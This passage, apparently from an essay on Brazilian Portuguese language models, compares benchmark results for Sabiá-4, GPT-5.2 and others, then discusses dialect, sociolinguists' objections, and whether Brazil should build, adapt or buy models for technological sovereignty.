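| Knowledge of federal laws (%) | 97.4 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Legal drafting as a lawyer (out of 10) | 7.49 | 8.07 | 8.73 | 8.90 |
| Legal drafting as a judge (out of 10) | 5.08 | 6.66 | 6.99 | 7.48 |
| Using tools in Portuguese (%) | 72.2 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Following instructions (%) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
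| Conversation (% of wins against GPT-4o) | 53.8 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 68.1 |

Sabiá-4 scored highest only on the federal laws task, which requires matching an excerpt to the right law or a law to the right excerpt. This mostly tests memory, and the Brazilian legal corpus evidently helped. The global models recalled the laws less accurately but wrote better petitions and judgments.

On the exams, Sabiá-4 scored 8.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro but only 1.4 below the version of GPT-5.2 that answers without reasoning first. Sabiá-4 had no reasoning mode either, and Maritaca lists one as future work. Most of the gap with Gemini therefore seems to come from reasoning rather than weaker Portuguese.

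Maritaca's staff have also published a test with less favourable results for their own model. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, took 1,000 real conversations between Brazilians and chatbots, and had judge models check each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.2 came first of 16 models with 88.6. Qwen3-235B, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 80.1, and Sabiá-4 came ninth with 70.2. The method may favour some of the winners, since GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria using sample answers from itself, a Qwen model and Gemini 3 Pro, and there was no check against human opinion. Still, Sabiá-4 was one of the three judges, and it produced the same ranking as the other two.

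Brazilian models compare better with their rivals when price is considered. In tests by Laitz and colleagues, Maritaca's cheaper model, Sabiazinho-4, beat four similarly priced rivals at legal drafting, federal laws and conversation, although GPT-5 Mini was far better at using tools. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test of following instructions based on eight works of Brazilian literature, GPT-5.2 scored 98.5%. Sabiazinho-4 scored 87.0% for 13 cents, beating Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at less than an eighth of the cost.

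Models can still do better in English than in Portuguese. Souza (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, gave four models Brazilian medical case reports in both languages. All four, including the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, were 7.5 to 12.1 points more accurate in English at retrieving the diagnosis. Most showed no clear difference between the languages in suggesting possible diagnoses, ordering exams or planning treatment. Diseases endemic to Brazil were easier than the rest. Since Sabiá-4 also retrieved diagnoses better in English, more Portuguese training evidently doesn't remove this gap automatically.

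Models trained on Portuguese are no longer generally more accurate. In these tests, the best global models are more accurate in Portuguese than the best Brazilian ones on nearly everything. Training on Portuguese still helps with specifically Brazilian knowledge, and it still helps small or cheap models.

### Culture and dialect

The evidence mildly favours Portuguese training for tasks about Brazilian culture. *BRoverbs* (2025), a test of Brazilian proverbs, cites earlier results in which Sabiá improved more on tasks written in Portuguese than on translated ones, and Curió 7B's largest gains on *PoETa v2* were on Brazilian subjects. Higher accuracy doesn't resolve the complaint about bias, however, and Almeida and colleagues admit that nobody has yet assessed bias in Portuguese thoroughly.

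In one test of dialect, a model trained specifically for Brazilian Portuguese did worse than three that were not. Freitag and Gois (2024), in *Performance in a dialectal profiling task of LLMs*, asked four models to write a Facebook profile for a T-shirt shop in the language of each of Brazil's 27 states, counting the Federal District. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini varied their pronouns, verb agreement and interjections. Maritaca's Sabiá-2, the Brazilian Portuguese model, showed no dialect variation.

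The researchers then removed the place names and asked the models to work out the intended state. Sabiá-2 failed to name a state in 91% of cases and Gemini in 88%, while the two GPT models were right a little over 20% of the time.

It is hard to say how bad this is, because three human experts in dialect did the same task and their agreement with the intended states was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The texts may not have contained enough genuine dialect to identify. Gemini's sample from "the heart of the Amazon" includes *visse?*, an expression that another answer, from GPT-4o, describes as typical of Pernambuco, a state on the northeastern coast. A model that avoids dialect may be less of a nuisance than one that caricatures it. All four models are also old, and the experiment doesn't show how Sabiá-4 would do.

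The experiment does show that training on Portuguese doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to how different Brazilians speak. Whether a model understands people who use dialect perhaps matters more to users than whether it can write in dialect, but the experiment didn't test understanding.

### The sociolinguists' objection

In *Diversidade linguística e inclusão digital*, Raquel Freitag, a linguist at the Federal University of Sergipe, responds to the Brazilian government's AI plan, which aims for advanced models in Portuguese that reflect the country's diversity. She objects that Portuguese is not Brazil's only language. Municipalities have made 23 other languages co-official, starting with the Indigenous languages Tukano, Baniwa and Nheengatu, and federal law recognises Libras, the Brazilian sign language. In her view, a model limited to one language and one variety of it would strengthen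 existing prejudice against the others.

She describes a cycle in which well-documented varieties supply the training data, models reproduce those varieties, and the varieties become still more dominant. This is plausible, but neither she nor anyone else cited here has measured the effect on how Brazilians speak or write.

Although Carolina's texts have clear licences and known sources, the corpus is open to the same objection that it isn't representative, since its wikis, court rulings and legislation are mostly in standard written Portuguese.

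Freitag proposes using recordings that linguists already have. In *Linguistics for a Brazilian Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, she writes that decades of transcribed and labelled speech lie unused on flash drives and in scattered archives. She and other researchers proposed a shared platform to collect this material and record more, but their funding application was approved on merit and received no money.

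She expects grammatical labels to reduce the amount of text that language models need, which seems doubtful because current models learn such distinctions from unlabelled text. Her argument about speech is much better. The government plan includes automatic transcription of remote medical consultations, and a system trained mainly on prestigious accents could work poorly for patients who speak differently. Even a fairly small collection of regional recordings could help with this.

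It would be much harder to do the same for the more than 250 other languages that she counts in Brazil, because many have very little recorded text. In a 2024 study listed on the ACL Anthology's *Marcelo Finger* page, Serras, Carpi, Branco and Finger estimated the complexity of a large set of Indigenous South American languages from how far software can compress their texts. Most of the expected properties held, but the measures were less stable than on Indo-European languages. The study produced no model or tool for speakers of these languages, but it gives a practical reason to include the languages in research, since methods developed on European languages may work less reliably elsewhere.

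## Should Brazil depend on foreign language models?

On most tests, the best foreign models are more accurate in Portuguese than Brazilian ones, so the case for national models now rests mainly on control. Brazilian writers usually discuss this in terms of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run and control the technology it relies on.

### Finger's own position

Finger has written little about sovereignty in his work on Portuguese models. The word doesn't appear in the chapter that he and nine colleagues published in April 2026. Their guide to deciding whether to train a model from scratch comes closest to the subject. Carpi and colleagues consider training from scratch worthwhile if the developer's central aim is to master a niche and the model is a "key strategic asset". If "good enough" performance will do, they recommend adapting an existing model. This advice applies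 to developers in general, including banks and ministries.

They point out that adapting somebody else's model means giving up control over its original training data, but this is equally true of a Brazilian model whose makers kept their data secret.

According to Spira, IBM and two Brazilian public agencies, Capes and CNPq, supported Finger's work on his 2021 essay, *Inteligência Artificial e os rumos do processamento do português brasileiro*. Accepting IBM's support doesn't show what he thinks about depending on foreign companies.

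Finger also talks about AI in a Rádio USP column, *De Olho na IA* ("Keeping an Eye on AI"). *A personalidade das LLMs* (Avanza, 2026) presents the episode of 28 August 2026, which was about AI's development from machine learning to training by humans. He may have discussed foreign companies in other broadcasts.

Finger's known arguments for Portuguese resources are about scarcity and provenance. Others in the field talk about sovereignty, though that doesn't show that Finger agrees with them. The speaker in *IA, ética e soberania em código aberto* (2025), a talk about Tucano and GigaVerbo, named digital sovereignty as one of the challenges of building AI in Brazil and called for more open, local work.

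### What dependence means in practice

Suppose a state prosecutor's office pays an American company to summarise its case files with a language model. The company could withdraw the service, retire the version of the model that the office had tested, or raise the price once staff relied on it. The files would go to the company's servers, and the office would have no say over what the model had learned about, for example, land disputes.

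The most discussed risk is losing access. Coutinho (2026) gives an example in *Soberania Cognitiva*, an opinion article on a Brazilian defence website. She writes that Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to 12 American companies. Brazil lost nothing it already had, but the episode shows that a foreign company can decide who gets its strongest model. It is a weaker argument for a national model, because a Brazilian model well behind the best foreign ones couldn't have replaced Mythos Preview.

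Price rises matter less if the office can easily change supplier. In an article published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2024), Rafael Cardoso Sampaio said he had asked civil servants how they would stop using GPT if, within ten years, it became the AI equivalent of Teams, Microsoft's workplace software. An office can prepare by keeping its own test cases to check a replacement quickly, and by avoiding features that only one supplier offers.

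Keeping data out of foreign hands is harder. Coutinho points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Renting an American company's servers in São Paulo therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. The prosecutor's files would be better protected with a Chinese model running on the office's own machines than with a Brazilian model on an American cloud service.

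*Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon and colleagues, 2025) lists dependence on foreign cloud services as one consequence of lacking AI sovereignty. It even equates AI sovereignty with sovereignty over data. That makes sense for the prosecutor's files, but it leaves out the machines needed to process them.

An open corpus such as Carolina helps with some of these risks much more than others:

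| Risk | What an open Portuguese corpus contributes | What else Brazil would need |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Text for training a replacement | A good model, and machines to run it |
| Price rises | Lower costs for new competitors | Tests and software that make switching easy |
| Data leaving the country | Nothing directly | Servers under Brazilian control, and staff to run them |
| No say over content | Known, removable texts for models trained only on the corpus | Chips, money and staff for training |

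Chips and money are a much bigger obstacle than text. Independent estimates of the cost of pre-training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from $63 million to about $100 million. The lower figure assumes a price of one dollar an hour for an A100, a graphics processor made by the American company Nvidia, which implies 63 million processor-hours. A Brazilian centre running 1,000 of these processors continuously would need just over seven years to do that much computing. Matching GPT-4 probably costs far less now, but the best models have also improved.

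Training models domestically also relies on imported chips. Coutinho describes American control as a set of overlapping laws and names the AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026 as the one covering hardware. A country that trained its own model on American processors would depend less on OpenAI but would still need Nvidia and the US government's goodwill.

Luca Belli, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, describes AI sovereignty as a stack of elements that depend on one another. In *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial* (2025), he concludes that most countries don't have it. If so, complete sovereignty is a poor target for Brazil. Brazil would do better to ask which kinds of dependence could do serious harm and what reducing them would cost.

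### Build, adapt or buy

The best argument for training Brazilian models from scratch is that the developers know and control everything that goes into them. They can choose the texts, check the licences and design a tokeniser for Portuguese, without inheriting behaviour from a model whose training they can't inspect. They also gain experience in pre-training. If Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing models that anyone can download, a country that had only adapted them would have to learn pre-training from the beginning. Engineers who have trained a model are presumably also better at judging the ones a ministry wants to buy.

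This is difficult to do at a useful scale. Tucano 2 had a small budget, but its developers claim an advantage only over models of similar size. Even Maritaca, which has a commercial interest in demand for Brazilian models, built Sabiá-4 on an existing general model.

Training from scratch makes more sense for a small model with a narrow job. Finger's pPeLLE, for example, did well at sorting audit rulings.

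For general use, adapting an open foreign model removes several of the practical risks at far lower cost. The prosecutor's office could download the parameters and run the model on its own machines, so the original developer couldn't switch it off, charge more for it or read the files. The quality is good too, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B beat Sabiá-4 in Maritaca's own test of Brazilian conversations.

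The office would still need expensive hardware. That model has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 118 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but an ordinary office computer has far less memory than that. Smaller offices would probably have to share a public service.

Adaptation also gives Brazil little control over the original training or future versions. A downloaded model remains usable but becomes outdated, and its successor depends on the foreign developer. Using Qwen would shift some of Brazil's dependence from American companies to a Chinese one, Alibaba. Further training on Portuguese text can change how the model behaves, but it won't reveal what data Alibaba originally used.

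Buying access to the best global systems brings immediate results. Sampaio's article in IHU cites the federal attorney general's office (AGU) and the audit court (TCU) as successes. Public employees said that GPT "pays for itself", because its monthly cost for several users was much lower than the cost of the hours it saved. If access costs R$150 a month, for example, and an hour of staff time costs R$75, a user who saves two hours a month covers the cost. Public money could then fund applications, such as helping clinics transcribe consultations, instead of a less capable model.

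The evidence for those savings is thin because it consists of what employees said in early 2024 or earlier. A proper estimate would subtract the time spent checking the output and the losses from errors nobody caught. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the case for buying is probably stronger now. The risk of lock-in is probably greater too, because offices are likely to use a better model for more of their work.

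Adapting an open model currently looks like the best choice for sensitive files. Buying access is reasonable for less sensitive work if the office can change supplier. Brazil would need a more specific reason to train a large model from scratch, such as a legal duty to account for every text used to train it. Wanting a national model isn't enough, because the money could do more elsewhere.

### The Brazilian AI Plan

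The federal government's Brazilian AI Plan for 2024–2028, which follows a national strategy from 2021, includes national language models among its aims. The science ministry, MCTI, reports that 300 people and 117 institutions took part in preparing it. The ministry held six workshops and more than 30 bilateral meetings, and received 289 proposals through the national science and technology council. A working group of officials, industry representatives and academics then compiled the material.

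In slides from August 2025, MCTI says it aims to develop language models in Portuguese with national data that reflect cultural diversity. It also wants to train people on a large scale and equip the country with powerful computers. That combination is sensible, since Portuguese text is of limited use to a developer without the computers to train a model.

The wording doesn't require training from scratch, so a team could satisfy it by continuing Qwen's pre-training on Brazilian text. Whether the resulting model counts as sovereign depends on which risks the government wants to reduce. It would protect the prosecutor's files if the office ran the model itself, but it wouldn't let anyone audit the data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

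The goal should count as met when public bodies can obtain the model, know its licence and running costs, and compare it with the best open alternative on Portuguese tasks. An announcement alone isn't enough, because the government could still fund a model that nobody uses.

Santos Júnior (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and AI governance*, compares the Brazilian plan with America's AI Action Plan and distinguishes claiming sovereignty from having the instruments for it. These instruments would include computing time, procurement rules and long-term salaries for engineers. A university can release a corpus without controlling any of them.

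CyberBRICS (2026), a research project on digital policy in the BRICS countries, describes Brazil as having important strategic assets but persistent structural bottlenecks. It recommends a long-term national project that combines infrastructure, science, industry and governance, with short- and medium-term priorities and measures of progress. These recommendations are about digital sovereignty in general, but they apply well to language models, where people can easily mistake releasing a model for making the country less dependent.

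Infrastructure is also politically contentious. Coutinho complains that Brazil is giving up billions of reais in tax revenue so that foreign companies can build computing capacity in Brazil with Brazilian energy. She sees a brief political opportunity to discuss safeguards. One possibility would be to limit the tax breaks to companies that reserve some computing time for Brazilian universities and public bodies. Without such a condition, a data centre in Brazil may do little for Brazilian model builders.

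Revista Opera's *A geopolítica da IA e o projeto de dominação dos EUA* (2026) goes further and calls public AI infrastructure a decisive step towards ending American "digital colonisation" of Brazil. It also accuses the United States of answering every attempt at technological autonomy with tariffs and threats. This is an opinion piece, and "every" is a very strong claim. But if it is even partly right, the government should include possible retaliation in the cost of building its own systems, along with chips and salaries.

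### Does "sovereignty" describe Carolina?

Carolina is a Brazilian project, but "sovereignty" is an awkward description of it. Anyone can download the corpus, and foreign companies can train models on it if they respect the texts' licences. IBM helps fund the centre where Finger's team works, and the team distributes the corpus through Hugging Face, an American platform.

The choice of platform is the least serious of these points, since the whole corpus fits on a memory stick and the university could easily move it to another server. IBM's money matters more, because losing it could slow future work. But the funding doesn't give IBM control over copies that people have already downloaded.

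The openness is deliberate, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants Brazil to gain an advantage over foreign companies. OpenAI or Google could use the team's work to improve its own Portuguese models and sell access to them in Brazil. The gain would probably be small, though. Carolina is less than a thousandth the size of the text Meta reportedly used for LLaMA-65B, and companies that crawl the web have probably already collected much of the same material.

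Open data is more useful to a small Brazilian team than to a large foreign company, which can pay people to find texts, check licences and remove duplicates. A university group may not be able to do that, so free access to work that has taken years can determine whether it trains a model. This is the best reply to the objection about openness, and it holds even if foreign companies use the corpus too. However, the group saves only on data and still has to find processors for training.

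Restricting Carolina to Brazilians would do more harm than good. Some of its texts have licences that require people to share adapted versions on the same terms. A restriction would also shut out researchers abroad who work on Portuguese, such as the team in Bonn, Germany, that developed Tucano. Brazilians can download and run Tucano without asking its developers, whereas an office that rents a model from a Brazilian company still depends on that company. The terms of access can matter more than the developer's nationality, although a Brazilian supplier is easier to take to court in Brazil.

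Carpi and colleagues similarly recommend open licences for the models themselves wherever possible, with terms that discourage harmful uses. Such a licence would let a Brazilian public body keep and modify its own copy of a model, but the restrictions would be hard to enforce against someone who had downloaded the model abroad.
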